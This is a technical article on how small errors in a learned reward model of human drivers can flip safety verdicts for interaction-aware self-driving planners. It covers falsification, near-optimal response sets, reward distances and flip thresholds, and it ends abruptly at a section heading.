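# How small errors in a learned model of drivers' preferences change safety verdicts on self-driving cars

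## How a safety check comes to depend on a model of the other driver

The software that plans a self-driving car's movements needs to predict what nearby human drivers will do next. Some designs make this prediction with a reward function, a formula that scores each possible manoeuvre by how much a human driver supposedly likes it. Engineers estimate the formula from recordings of people driving. They can then reuse it to check whether the car is safe, and a small error in the formula may determine the result. Researchers began to study this problem formally in the late 2010s.

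A lane change shows how a safety check comes to depend on a model of the other driver. A white self-driving car has to move into the next lane, where a human-driven orange car is approaching from slightly behind. The white car's model predicts that the orange car's driver, who cares about her own safety, will slow down to make room, so the white car moves in front of her. *Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars* (Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia, 2019) builds its analysis around a scene like this and sketches two ways it can continue. In trajectory A, the orange car does what the model predicted, and the lane change is safe. Trajectory B differs only slightly from A but may end in a collision.

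### A planner that expects a reaction

The older method predicts the orange car's path first, then plans a route that stays clear of it. Because the prediction comes first, it cannot depend on what the white car does, which amounts to assuming that nobody on the road will react. In *INTERACT*, Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) trace two familiar faults to this assumption: overly cautious driving and, at the extreme, a "frozen robot" that never finds a gap it can use.

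*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a car that predicts how a human driver will react to its actions and uses that prediction to plan them. The car merges in front of a human driver to get her to slow down, and at an intersection it backs up slightly so that she goes first. It finds these manoeuvres by optimisation; nobody programmed them by hand. Software of this type is called an interaction-aware planner.

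Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, her doctoral thesis, sets out the calculation step by step. Time advances in short steps. The state x holds the position, heading and speed of both cars. At each step the white car applies a control u_R (R for robot), which consists of steering and acceleration, the orange driver applies her own control u_H, and a rule f for the physics gives the next state:

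next x = f(x, u_R, u_H)

The planner looks N steps ahead. Over that horizon it adds up the white car's own reward, R_R, which favours progress into the new lane and penalises closeness to the other car. But R_R also depends on what the orange car does, and here the model of the driver comes in. For any candidate plan u_R, now a whole sequence of controls, the planner computes the driver's best response b. This is the sequence that scores highest on the human reward R_H if the white car carries out u_R:

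b(x, u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

The planner then picks the plan that scores best with that response included:

plan = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, b(x, u_R))

The car carries out only the first step of this plan. It then measures the new state and repeats the calculation for the next N steps, a scheme called model predictive control. Replanning gives the white car a chance to back out if the orange driver has not braked, though its chance of succeeding depends on how far it has already moved over.

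One optimisation sits inside another here, a cost that *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, also points out. No closed formula for b exists, so the planner has to solve the inner problem whenever it evaluates a plan. To improve the plan it also needs to know how b shifts when u_R shifts. Sadigh gets this from the fact that R_H is flat at its maximum: its slope with respect to u_H is zero there, and differentiating that condition gives

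∂b/∂u_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ · ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

The planner follows this gradient towards better plans, so a mistake in R_H can make the predicted response wrong and also steer the search towards a manoeuvre that the car would never have tried with a better model.

In game theory this is a leader-follower (or Stackelberg) game, in which the car commits to a plan and the driver responds. Sadigh arrived at it by simplifying a fuller game in which each side tries to influence the other without knowing the other's reward. The full game takes too much computation to solve, and people do not work out equilibria in everyday tasks anyway. The simpler version requires the planner to have a full view of both cars' physical state and the driver to guess the car's plan correctly. Sadigh defends the assumption about the driver on the ground that the horizon is short. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*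 (2022), a review, adds that the driver must be rational and treat the car's plan as fixed, and that the car must be able to assess the driver's costs. Sadigh concedes that the model would work badly in adversarial encounters.

Ten licensed drivers took part in a driving-simulator study of the model. In one test, the white car's reward included a penalty on the human's squared speed, so the car was optimized partly to slow the human down. The car merged in front, and participants drove significantly slower than in a control condition without the penalty. Their speeds still did not match those of a simulated driver who followed the model's reward function, R_H, exactly. The model predicted the direction of their reaction correctly but its size only roughly. That accuracy is enough for getting people to slow down, but it may not be enough to support a claim that two cars will never collide.

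Newer data support the idea that drivers react, but offer less support for the idea that they optimise. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, analysed 50 drivers who met three types of autonomous vehicle at a simulated four-way intersection. In the model fitted to one layout, drivers brake when a vehicle that always yields comes close, and accelerate when the vehicle never yields, apparently because they expect it to be gone in time. The analysis fits the driver's acceleration directly to the recent positions of both vehicles, without a reward function. Broaddus and colleagues regard the optimality assumptions in game-theoretic models as idealistic.

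The 2016 formulation is still in use. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) starts from the same shared dynamics and receding horizon. Reactive models have spread more slowly elsewhere. On nuPlan, a benchmark that replays real driving logs in simulation, Distelzweig and colleagues found that the strongest earlier planners to reason about other road users still assumed that everyone else keeps a constant velocity. Their own planner uses a neural network that predicts a separate reaction to each of several candidate manoeuvres. That network contains no explicit reward for the driver, but the plan depends just as much on a learned model of her.

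### Learning what the driver wants

R_H comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain recorded behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward.

Sadigh writes the driver's reward at each time step as a weighted sum of features, r_H = w · φ, and adds it up over the horizon to get R_H. The features φ describe what a driver might care about, and the weights w describe how much she cares. There are five:

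- distance to the edges of the road, in the form c₁·exp(−c₂·d²), where d is the distance; the value is large at the edge and fades quickly away from it
- distance to the middle of the lane, in a similar form
- heading relative to the direction of the road
- speed, as the squared difference from the speed limit
- closeness to the other car, as a bump centred on that car and stretched along its heading

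The designers choose this list, and the data determine only the weights. If the list omits something that matters to the orange driver, no amount of recorded driving will add it.

Real drivers do not follow the best-scoring trajectory exactly, so the fitting procedure needs some tolerance for noise. The usual device is the noisily rational driver, also called Boltzmann-rational, for whom the probability of a trajectory grows exponentially with its reward:

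P(u_H | x, w) = exp(R_H(x, u_R, u_H)) / (the integral of exp(R_H) over all alternative u_H)

A trajectory that scores one unit higher than another is about 2.7 times as probable, and one that scores two units higher is about 7.4 times as probable. Maximum likelihood fitting then chooses the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable. If the recorded driver always braked early when another car came near, weights that barely penalize closeness would make those recordings improbable, so the fit would move towards a stronger penalty.

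Sadigh's recordings came from a single driver in a simulator where the autonomous cars followed precomputed routes. The learned reward therefore explains how one person drove among cars that did not respond to her. In the lane change, the planner applies this reward to whoever is driving the orange car.

The planner also ignores the fitted model's uncertainty. The model is a probability distribution, but the planner uses only its peak, the best response b, so it treats a driver who the model predicts will probably brake as one who certainly will. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021), which tests one of the earliest driver models of this kind, describes the same step: the learned reward goes into an agent that maximises it. *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*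 (2018) argues for keeping the whole distribution, conditional on the car's own future plan. Sadigh also lists a probabilistic model among the next steps.

### Proofs, searches and samples

A safety check needs a specification, which is a requirement precise enough to test. For the lane change, it could be "the two cars never collide within the planning horizon". Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, expresses such a requirement in a form a computer can evaluate. One version, signal temporal logic, also gives a numerical result. If the specification requires the gap between the cars to stay positive at every step, the result is the smallest gap over the whole horizon, and a positive value means the car met the specification. A safety verdict is the conclusion that the car does or does not meet the specification, under stated assumptions about other road users.

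Different methods of reaching a safety verdict support different conclusions. Verification proves that the specification holds for every behaviour in a stated set. The guarantee depends on the model of the cars being right and doesn't cover behaviour outside the set. Verification normally requires access to the system's internals, as *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) notes. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) adds that after a change to the controller, engineers can often repair the proof with a minor update, whereas they would have to repeat their road tests.

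Falsification searches a set of behaviours for one that breaks the specification. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) recommends it for discovering failures that nobody had thought of. Finding such a behaviour shows that the car is unsafe under the stated assumptions and gives engineers an example to study. If the search finds none, the car may still be unsafe, because the algorithm may not have looked where the failure is. The 2019 study by Sadigh and colleagues poses its central problem as falsification, although it has "verifying" in its title.

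Statistical testing estimates how often failures happen. If a car had fatal accidents at the tolerated rate of p per kilometre, its chance of driving N kilometres without one would be about exp(−pN). That chance falls below 5 per cent after roughly 3/p kilometres and below 0.01 per cent after about 9.2/p. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) gives 2.99 to 9.21 as the range of the factor multiplying 1/p. If the tolerated rate were one fatal accident per 100 million kilometres, a figure chosen only for illustration, the car would have to cover 300 to 920 million kilometres without a fatal accident. This would bound the rate of fatal accidents for the kinds of roads and drivers the car met, but would not rule out a collision in any particular lane change.

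### Which drivers the check covers

Verification and falsification both need a specified set of human behaviours. Testing in simulation needs simulated drivers and a probability for each action they might take. In all three, the model of the human driver determines which behaviours the check examines. Only road tests use real drivers, and they are too expensive to run for every software change.

For the white car, the most cautious set contains everything the orange car could physically do, including accelerating into the gap or swerving at the white car for no reason. Hardly any lane change in traffic would pass a check against this set, and Sadigh and colleagues reject this adversarial treatment of people as extremely conservative. At the other extreme, the set could contain only the best response b. That check would be nearly circular, because the planner chose its manoeuvre for scoring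 well against b, and the score already included a penalty for collisions. Checking the same pair of trajectories again will rarely reveal anything new.

A useful check has to lie between these extremes. The 2019 study includes every trajectory that scores nearly as well as b under R_H, with an error bound, delta, setting how much lower the score can be. The learned reward therefore affects both the white car's plan and which reactions to that plan are checked. If R_H overstates how much the orange driver dislikes close calls, the white car cuts in too tightly, and trajectory B may score too low to be included in the check.

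An error in R_H is easy to confuse with other errors that also end in a collision. Sensor noise gives the planner a wrong state x, for example by placing the orange car two metres farther away than it is. A better sensor helps, and the next measurement may correct the mistake. An error in the white car's own reward R_R gives it a wrong goal, such as putting too much weight on finishing the lane change quickly. Its engineers wrote that function and can read and change it. With an error in R_H, the white car can measure the scene perfectly and pursue a sensible goal but still be wrong about what the orange driver will do, because it is wrong about what she wants. Nobody can look up her actual reward function, if she has one. The evidence for it is her behaviour, and much of that comes too late for the current manoeuvre.

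Some error in the learned reward R_H is unavoidable, so a check that demanded a perfect model would never pass anything. Requiring safety under every possible error would be no more useful, because one can nearly always construct a driver who causes a crash if the error is allowed to be large enough. The important question is how large the error can be before the verdict on the lane change turns from safe to unsafe.

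## What counts as a small error in a learned reward

How much error the lane change can absorb depends on how one measures the error. Sadigh and colleagues measure it between two functions. One is the learned reward R_H, which the white car plans with. The other is the true human reward, R_H†, which by assumption the orange driver maximises. The learned reward is within an error bound δ (delta) of the true one if

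|R_H(x⁰, u_R, u_H) − R_H†(x⁰, u_R, u_H)| < δ for every x⁰, u_R and u_H

The start state x⁰, the car's controls u_R and the driver's controls u_H determine a trajectory, so δ limits the disagreement on every trajectory the two cars could produce. This is a worst-case bound, not an average. If the two functions differ by 5 when the cars pass within half a metre of each other and agree everywhere else, δ must exceed 5, however rarely drivers get that close.

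### Errors that the weights cannot express

If only the weights had been wrong, five numbers could describe the error, one per feature. Suppose the weight on closeness is off by 0.1, the closeness feature never exceeds 1, and the horizon has five steps. The two rewards then differ by at most 0.5 on any trajectory.

But the orange driver may also care about something that none of the five features describes, such as a lorry tailgating her. The formula may also have the wrong shape. The learned reward penalises driving 10 km/h below the limit as much as driving 10 km/h above it, while a driver in a hurry may mind only driving below it. And the person in the orange car is probably not the person whose driving the engineers recorded. Sadigh and colleagues intend δ to cover all of these cases, and it can, because it compares only the totals that the two functions give to a trajectory.

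Any stated value of δ depends on the horizon and the range of controls. R_H is a sum over the horizon, so doubling the horizon can double the δ that results from the same error per step. The speed feature is the squared difference from the speed limit, so an error of 0.01 in its weight changes the reward by 1 per step for a car 10 m/s off the limit and by 9 for a car 30 m/s off. Without a cap on speed, no finite δ exists.

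The definition also bounds the error across all scenes, although a check of one lane change involves only one start state and one plan for the white car. Errors in other scenes cannot affect the result of that check. A bound for all scenes is convenient because the car replans constantly, but one badly modelled scene can inflate it.

### Scale and shift

Suppose the white car has begun to move over and the orange driver has three possible responses. The learned reward is −1.00 for braking, −1.02 for holding her speed, which ends in a collision, and −3.00 for swerving onto the hard shoulder. Multiplying all three by ten leaves braking the best option, at −10.0 against −10.2 and −30.0, so a driver who always takes the best option behaves as before. But if the true reward is also multiplied by ten, every difference between the learned and true rewards becomes ten times larger, and so does δ.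 Readers therefore can't judge from a δ of 0.1 how well the model predicts driving unless they also know the scale.

Shifting every reward by the same amount causes a different problem. If the true driver loses 50 units of reward whenever a car merges in front of her, whatever she does next, her three rewards become −51.00, −51.02 and −53.00. She still brakes, but δ has to exceed 50.

Sadigh and colleagues give a weaker condition that deals with this. It compares differences in reward between two trajectories, ξ_A and ξ_B:

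|(R_H†(ξ_A) − R_H†(ξ_B)) − (R_H(ξ_A) − R_H(ξ_B))| ≤ 2δ

If both trajectories are responses to the same merge, the 50 cancels. But Sadigh and colleagues state the condition for all pairs, including those in which the white car merges in one trajectory and stays in its lane in the other, and for those pairs the 50 does not cancel. Requiring the condition only for pairs with the same start state and the same plan for the white car fixes this. Their proof still holds, since it uses only such pairs.

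With that restriction, the condition limits how much the error can vary across possible human responses for a given scene and plan. The largest and smallest errors can differ by at most 2δ, so the smallest usable δ is half that difference. In the example, every error is 50, so the difference is zero and the driver's resentment no longer counts. Scale still counts, because multiplying the rewards also multiplies the differences between them.

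### What one unit of reward means

The noisily rational driver model gives reward differences a unit, because a trajectory whose reward is d lower than another's has exp(−d) times the probability density. This works only because R_H has a coefficient of one in the exponent. Other versions of the model use exp(βR_H), where β describes how consistently the driver picks high-reward trajectories. In those versions, doubling β and halving the reward leaves every prediction unchanged, so values of δ from models with different β are not comparable.

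In the 2019 study's simulated lane change, the search first finds a collision when δ reaches about 0.11. A driver whose true reward lies within δ of the learned one may choose any trajectory whose learned reward is less than 2δ below the best (derived in the next section). Here 2δ is about 0.22, so if the study left R_H on the scale of the fit, the colliding trajectory has roughly exp(−0.22), or 80%, of the density of the response the white car planned for.

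A trajectory is one point in a continuous space, so the probability of any exact trajectory is zero. A manoeuvre such as braking covers a region of that space, and its probability is the density added up over the region. A collision trajectory with four-fifths the density of a safe merge therefore does not imply that a collision is four-fifths as likely. Suppose holding speed has a reward 2 units lower than braking, and hence 0.135 times the density, but covers ten times the volume. Holding speed is then 1.35 times as probable as braking. If these were the only two manoeuvres, the driver would hold her speed 57 per cent of the time, although the trajectory with the highest reward is a braking one. The ratio of densities between two trajectories can also change if the same driving is described by positions instead of accelerations, because densities depend on the coordinates.

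The number of dimensions matters even more. A horizon of five steps with two controls per step gives ten numbers to choose. If R_H falls off quadratically around its peak, a trajectory drawn at random from the model scores on average 5 units below the best, and only about four draws in a million score within 0.22 of the best. So a check with δ at 0.11 would leave out nearly all the driving that the fitted model predicts.

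The discrepancy arises because the fit assumes a driver who follows the learned reward with random deviations, whereas the error bound assumes one who perfectly maximises a slightly different reward. One can absorb the randomness into the true reward by treating whatever the driver does as her optimum, but then a typical draw in this example needs a δ of about 2.5, more than twenty times as large.

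### Why more driving data may not shrink the error

Different rewards can explain the same behaviour, a problem known as partial identifiability. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that one should expect this ambiguity to be irreducible, since people can have different reasons for doing the same thing.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) gives an abstract example that also applies to driving. Suppose a driver prefers braking to changing lanes, and changing lanes to holding her speed, but the learned reward ranks the last two in the opposite order. When she can brake, her true reward and the learned one both predict that she will, so recordings of these situations can't distinguish the two if she always takes her best option. On ice, where she can't brake in time, her true reward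 predicts that she will change lanes, while the learned reward predicts that she will hold her speed.

A noisily rational driver reveals more, because she sometimes takes her second or third choice, and how often she takes each one shows how she ranks them. But the model divides exp(R_H) by its total over all human responses, so any term that is the same for every response cancels. No number of recordings would reveal the resentful driver's 50 units. Data alone can therefore never bound δ in its original form. They could bound the weaker version, but only with enough recordings of every relevant scene and a correct model of how people choose. A later section discusses why the second requirement is doubtful.

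Real recordings fall well short of the first. On a straight road, distance to the lane's middle and distance to the road's edge both depend on the car's sideways position. If the recorded driver rarely strays from the middle, different combinations of the two weights can fit the recordings almost equally well. The resulting rewards give similar scores to ordinary driving but may give very different scores to a swerve towards the edge. Varying the road width would help to separate the two features. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 theoretical result by Cao and colleagues that combining observations from several environments reduces the ambiguity.

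### Distances built to ignore harmless differences

People who compare learned rewards outside driving research have run into the same trouble with scale and shift. An ordinary distance between two reward functions can be huge even when they rank all behaviour identically. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that the distance can also be tiny when the two functions rank behaviour in opposite order, because any reward scaled towards zero comes arbitrarily close to its own negative. The bound δ has this weakness too. If the learned rewards range only from −0.01 to 0.01, a δ of 0.03 admits a driver with exactly reversed preferences.

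The usual alternative is a pseudometric, a distance that may be zero between functions that are not identical. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes it as well suited to rewards that differ numerically but lead to the same optimal behaviour. Gleave and colleagues proposed one called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first removes potential shaping, which means adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ discounts the future. Such additions only move reward between earlier and later steps. To cancel them, EPIC replaces R with

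C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where a is the action taken and the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen sample of transitions, known as the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1 and does not change when one rescales or shifts either reward.

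*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) develops a family of stricter distances. The version that Skalse and Abate use starts with all the rewards that differ from R by potential shaping, or by moving reward between the chance outcomes of an action without changing its average. It takes the smallest of these, scales it to length one, does the same for the other reward, and halves the distance between the results. A distance of 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies (rules for choosing actions) in the same order, and 1 means that they rank them in the opposite order. Two unrelated rewards, which are at right angles once scaled, have a distance of about 0.71. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

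These distances are designed to limit regret, which here is the amount of true reward the orange driver loses if she acts on the learned reward instead of her own. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance keeps the regret small. But a collision verdict depends on which action she takes. If she values braking and holding speed almost equally, she loses almost nothing by switching from one to the other, even though one of them ends in a crash. Only a distance of exactly zero would guarantee that the learned reward ranks her options as she does, and even then she could choose either of two tied options.

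EPIC can also miss large errors in rarely visited situations because it averages over a coverage distribution. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a task in which a point has to get around a wall to a goal. Mirage matches the true reward except near one remote spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. When the coverage distribution came from random movement, Mirage had an EPIC distance of only 0.017 from the true reward, compared with 0.036 for a reward fitted by regression. Yet agents trained on the regression reward earned −5.47 on average, close to the −5.19 earned by agents trained on the true reward, while those trained on Mirage earned −30.4. Mixing random movement with expert behaviour raised Mirage's distance to 0.397. Near-collisions are similarly rare in ordinary traffic. Sampling more widely has a drawback, because the learned reward may be unreliable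 in the added situations. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises EPIC for evaluating rewards outside their training data.

Potential shaping doesn't change which actions are best when the future is long and discounted, but it can when the horizon is as short as the white car's. Over N steps it adds γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(start state), and the driver's choices affect the final state. If Φ is the gap between the cars, a driver who plans only five steps ahead would get extra reward for ending up farther away, and might brake where she previously wouldn't have. EPIC would still put the original and shaped rewards at distance zero.

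The theory behind STARC assumes finitely many states and actions, and Skalse, Motwani and colleagues leave settings with several agents to future work. The distance can be estimated in a continuous space, but only roughly. For a simulated robot arm, the researchers estimated a distance of about 0.90 between a reward and a reshaped copy of itself, although the correct distance is zero. They estimated a distance of 1.71 between the reward and its reverse.

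### Four drivers and one learned reward

The three responses from the lane change show how poorly these measures can track behaviour. The learned reward is still −1.00 for braking, −1.02 for holding speed and −3.00 for the shoulder. The table compares it with the rewards of four possible true drivers. The adjusted δ comes from the weaker condition. The correlation distance is a simpler measure related to EPIC that Gleave and colleagues used as a baseline. It applies the same formula, √((1 − ρ)/2), to the total rewards of whole trajectories, here these three with equal weight.

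| True driver | Brake | Hold speed | Shoulder | δ | Adjusted δ | Correlation distance | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same preferences, ten times the scale | −10.0 | −10.2 | −30.0 | 27 | 9 | 0 | Brake |
| Resents the merge | −51.00 | −51.02 | −53.00 | 50 | 0 | 0 | Brake |
| Dreads the shoulder | −1.00 | −1.02 | −103.00 | 100 | 50 | 0.004 | Brake |
| Slightly impatient | −1.015 | −1.005 | −3.00 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.007 | Hold speed |

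The impatient driver is the only one who crashes, yet she has by far the smallest δ in its original form. Her correlation distance is also close to zero, and barely larger than that of the driver who dreads the shoulder and brakes as predicted, so a reader couldn't pick her out from that column.

A check based on δ would flag this driver. With δ just above 0.015, the check has to include every response within about 0.03 of the best, and holding speed is only 0.02 below. The same check would raise a false alarm about the driver who dreads the shoulder, because her adjusted δ of 50 allows all three responses even though she would never choose the one that collides. As long as δ is an upper bound, the check's only mistakes are false alarms like this one. Whether a given δ is small enough for the lane change depends on the reward gap between the response the white car expects and the highest-scoring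 response that ends in a collision. In this example, that gap is 0.02.

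## When a small error reverses the verdict

The impatient driver crashed with a δ just above 0.015, but a smaller error would have been enough. The learned reward is −1.00 for braking and −1.02 for holding speed. A driver whose true rewards are −1.0101 for braking and −1.0099 for holding speed also holds her speed, and her δ only has to exceed 0.0101. Every driver brakes if δ is at most 0.01, half the gap between the two learned rewards. This half-the-gap rule also holds for other plans and driver models, and follows from a theorem that Sadigh and colleagues prove about their search for collisions.

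### The falsification problem

The search starts after the white car has chosen its plan u_R from the start state x⁰. Both stay fixed, so the learned reward of a human response u can be written as R_H(u). The white car predicts the response b, which has the highest learned reward, M.

The orange driver may not choose b, because she maximises her true reward R_H†. The falsification problem is to find the response that is worst for the white car among all those that some possible driver would choose:

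minimise R_R(x⁰, u_R, u) over all responses u

subject to: some reward R_H† within δ of R_H has its maximum at u

Here "worst" means the lowest value of the white car's own reward, R_R, which penalises closeness. In the study's simple physics, each car moves according to its own controls, so fixing the plan also fixes the white car's path and its progress into the new lane. Only the closeness penalty depends on what the driver does. R_R adds up this penalty over the horizon, so a long near miss can score worse than a brief contact. Suppose a near miss is penalised 0.4 at each of five steps, while a contact is penalised 1.0 at one step and 0.1 at each of the other four. The totals are 2.0 and 1.4, so the search would return the near miss. Minimising the smallest gap between the cars instead avoids this problem. The theorem allows this because the change affects only the constraint.

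The constraint makes the problem look hopeless. For every candidate response, a program would have to determine whether any of infinitely many functions stays within δ of R_H and peaks at that response.

### Replacing the reward functions with one inequality

Theorem 1 of the 2019 study replaces the whole constraint with a condition on the learned reward:

R_H(u) > M − 2δ

The responses that satisfy this condition form the near-optimal set. The theorem is that a response belongs to this set if and only if some driver whose preferences fall within the error bound would choose it. Proving this requires showing both directions.

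Suppose first that a driver with true reward R_H† chooses u. Then three things hold:

- R_H(u) > R_H†(u) − δ, from the error bound at u
- R_H†(u) ≥ R_H†(b), because she likes u at least as much as b
- R_H†(b) > M − δ, from the error bound at b

Combining these inequalities gives R_H(u) > M − 2δ. The error bound δ is counted twice because the learned reward can be wrong about both trajectories, undervaluing u by almost δ and overvaluing b by almost δ.

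For the converse, take any response u with R_H(u) > M − 2δ. Sadigh and colleagues construct a driver who chooses it. Her true reward is R_H(u) + δ for u and R_H(v) − δ for every other response v. No R_H(v) exceeds M, so her reward for any other response is at most M − δ. Her reward for u is more than M − δ, so she prefers u to every other response.

The constructed reward differs from R_H by exactly δ, but the definition requires a difference of less than δ. A slightly smaller shift repairs the proof. The shortfall of u, g = M − R_H(u), is less than 2δ, so we can choose a number c between g/2 and δ. We then add c to the reward of u and subtract c from all the others. The driver's reward for u becomes M − g + c, and her reward for anything else is at most M − c. Since 2c is greater than g, she still prefers u. For example, if δ is 0.020 and the shortfall is 0.030, any c between 0.015 and 0.020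 works.

The original construction works unchanged under the weaker condition from the previous section, which limits differences between pairs of trajectories to at most 2δ. The near-optimal set then also includes responses exactly 2δ below the best.

A program now has to compute M once and then search for the worst response subject to a single inequality. Sadigh and colleagues point out that the same search works for a plan from a neural network, because the proof doesn't depend on how the white car found its plan.

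Optimisation research outside driving uses the same set. In *Near-optimal robust bilevel optimization*, Besançon, Anjos and Brotcorne (2019) study a leader whose constraints must hold for every response within a given tolerance of the follower's best. They replace each constraint with a search for the near-optimal response that violates it most. Their tolerance on the follower's loss corresponds to 2δ here.

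In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) also let the follower choose any response within a tolerance of the best. They note that an error in the follower's payoffs leads to responses that fall short of the best by an amount of the same order as the error. The theorem gives the constant as 2.

### The flip threshold

A one-line derivation from the inequality also gives a formula for the error at which the verdict changes. The 2019 study doesn't include this formula, and its thresholds come from a plot of R_R against δ.

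Among all responses that break the specification, let M_bad be the highest learned reward, or the least upper bound if no response attains it. The near-optimal set contains a response that breaks the specification exactly when M_bad > M − 2δ. Solving for δ gives

flip threshold = (M − M_bad) / 2

Because the inequality is strict, the verdict is still safe when δ equals the threshold and unsafe for every larger δ. If none of the driver's physically possible responses leads to a collision, there is no threshold and the plan is safe for any error. If a colliding response ties with b, the threshold is zero and any positive error bound makes the verdict unsafe.

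An engineer can therefore skip the repeated searches and look for the colliding response that the driver would like best. This still takes two optimisations, one for M and one for M_bad, and either can get stuck at a local optimum. If the search misses the best colliding response, M_bad comes out too low and the threshold too high, which makes the plan look safer than it is. If it misses the driver's best response, M and the threshold both come out too low, which makes the plan look less safe than it is.

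Guaranteeing a lower limit on the threshold requires a lower bound on M and an upper bound on M_bad. Evaluating R_H at any response gives a lower bound on M. An upper bound on M_bad is harder to get, because it requires a proof about every colliding response.

### Near ties

Suppose the learned reward is 1.00 for yielding to the white car and 0.97 for going ahead, and going ahead ends in a collision. The gap is 0.03, so the flip threshold is half that, 0.015. If δ is 0.016, the check has to allow for a driver who goes ahead because her true reward is 0.9855 for going and 0.9845 for yielding.

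The two manoeuvres may end many metres apart by the end of the horizon, but the driver does not move gradually from one to the other as δ grows, because braking halfway may suit her less than either yielding or going. As δ crosses the threshold, the worst response in the check changes from a slightly careless way of yielding to a collision. Gan and colleagues describe the same jump in general terms, noting that after a slight change in the follower's payoffs, she may switch to a response that is dramatically worse for the leader. She will not switch if her best response beats every alternative by more than the tolerance.

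An interaction-aware planner can choose a plan that creates a near tie between the other driver's options. Suppose the white car can wait and start its merge with a longer lead over the orange car. At a lead of four metres, the orange car's driver is indifferent between yielding and going, and every further metre adds 0.03 to her preference for yielding. If waiting delays the white car, and its closeness penalty does not already favour a longer lead, the best-scoring plan uses the shortest lead at which the model predicts that she will yield. That lead is four metres or very slightly more, where the flip threshold is almost zero. At five metres, the threshold would be 0.015.

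Besançon and colleagues give an abstract example of the same effect. The leader wants x to be as small as possible but not below zero. The follower picks the largest v that doesn't exceed 1 + x/10, and the leader needs v to be at least 1 − x/10. The leader's best choice is x = 0. The follower then picks v = 1, and any smaller v would violate the leader's requirement. If the leader raises x to 0.5, the follower picks v = 1.05 and the requirement falls to 0.95, so the leader can tolerate a shortfall of 0.1.

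Such a margin need not reduce the leader's payoff by much. For games with finitely many actions, Gan and colleagues bound the payoff a leader loses by planning for the follower's worst near-optimal response. On a payoff scale from 0 to 1, the loss is at most the tolerance divided by the "inducibility gap", which measures how clearly the leader can make any given action the follower's best one. The bound requires the tolerance to be smaller than that gap. These games also allow the leader to randomize its actions with probabilities it chooses, which is hard to imagine in a lane change.

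### Flat peaks

A verdict can also flip when the driver considers only the predicted manoeuvre but carries it out a little differently. The 2019 study does not derive this effect either.

Let d be the distance in metres between where the orange car ends up and where the model predicted it would be. For each d, take the highest-scoring response that leads there. If the reward is smooth and peaks at d = 0, its slope there is zero, and close to the peak it falls as

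R_H ≈ M − ½λd²

The curvature λ describes how sharply the driver's reward drops as she departs from the prediction. In the near-optimal set, ½λd² has to be less than 2δ, which gives

d < 2√(δ/λ)

Small errors can have large effects because the allowed displacement is proportional to the square root of δ. Dividing δ by 100 divides the displacement by only 10. The table shows the displacement for three curvatures, which are invented because the study doesn't report any. The two larger error bounds are the thresholds from the study's simulated intersection and lane change.

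| Curvature λ (per square metre) | δ = 0.001 | δ = 0.025 | δ = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.63 m | 3.2 m | 6.6 m |
| 0.1 | 0.20 m | 1.0 m | 2.1 m |
| 1 | 0.06 m | 0.32 m | 0.66 m |

Rearranging the formula gives the flip threshold for a plan that leaves a clearance of D metres. If a collision happens once the orange car is D metres from its predicted position, the threshold is λD²/4, so halving the clearance cuts the threshold to a quarter. With λ at 0.1, the threshold is 0.1 for a clearance of two metres, 0.025 for one metre and about 0.006 for half a metre.

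Specifications that are not about distance work in a similar way. Besançon and colleagues show that if a constraint holds with margin m, and each unit of change in the response shrinks that margin by at most K, the constraint still holds for any change up to m/K. Combining this with the parabola gives a flip threshold of at least λm²/(4K²). This bound requires the reward to fall at least as fast as the parabola everywhere, not just near the peak, because a second manoeuvre farther away could otherwise score almost as well as the first.

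When the driver can move in several directions, the one with the lowest curvature matters most, because a given δ allows the largest error there. Suppose the curvature is 1 per square metre sideways, because the driver cares about staying in her lane, but only 0.1 along the road. A δ of 0.025 then allows her to be about 0.3 metres off to the side or 1 metre too far forward. When a white car cuts in just ahead of her, the forward error is the dangerous one.

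The square root depends on a smooth peak inside the range of what the driver can do. If she is already braking as hard as she can, the learned reward may still be rising at that limit. The reward then falls linearly as she eases off the brake. If it falls by *a* per metre of displacement, the near-optimal set allows less than 2δ/*a* metres, so halving δ halves the displacement.

### Why a small change in the weights does less

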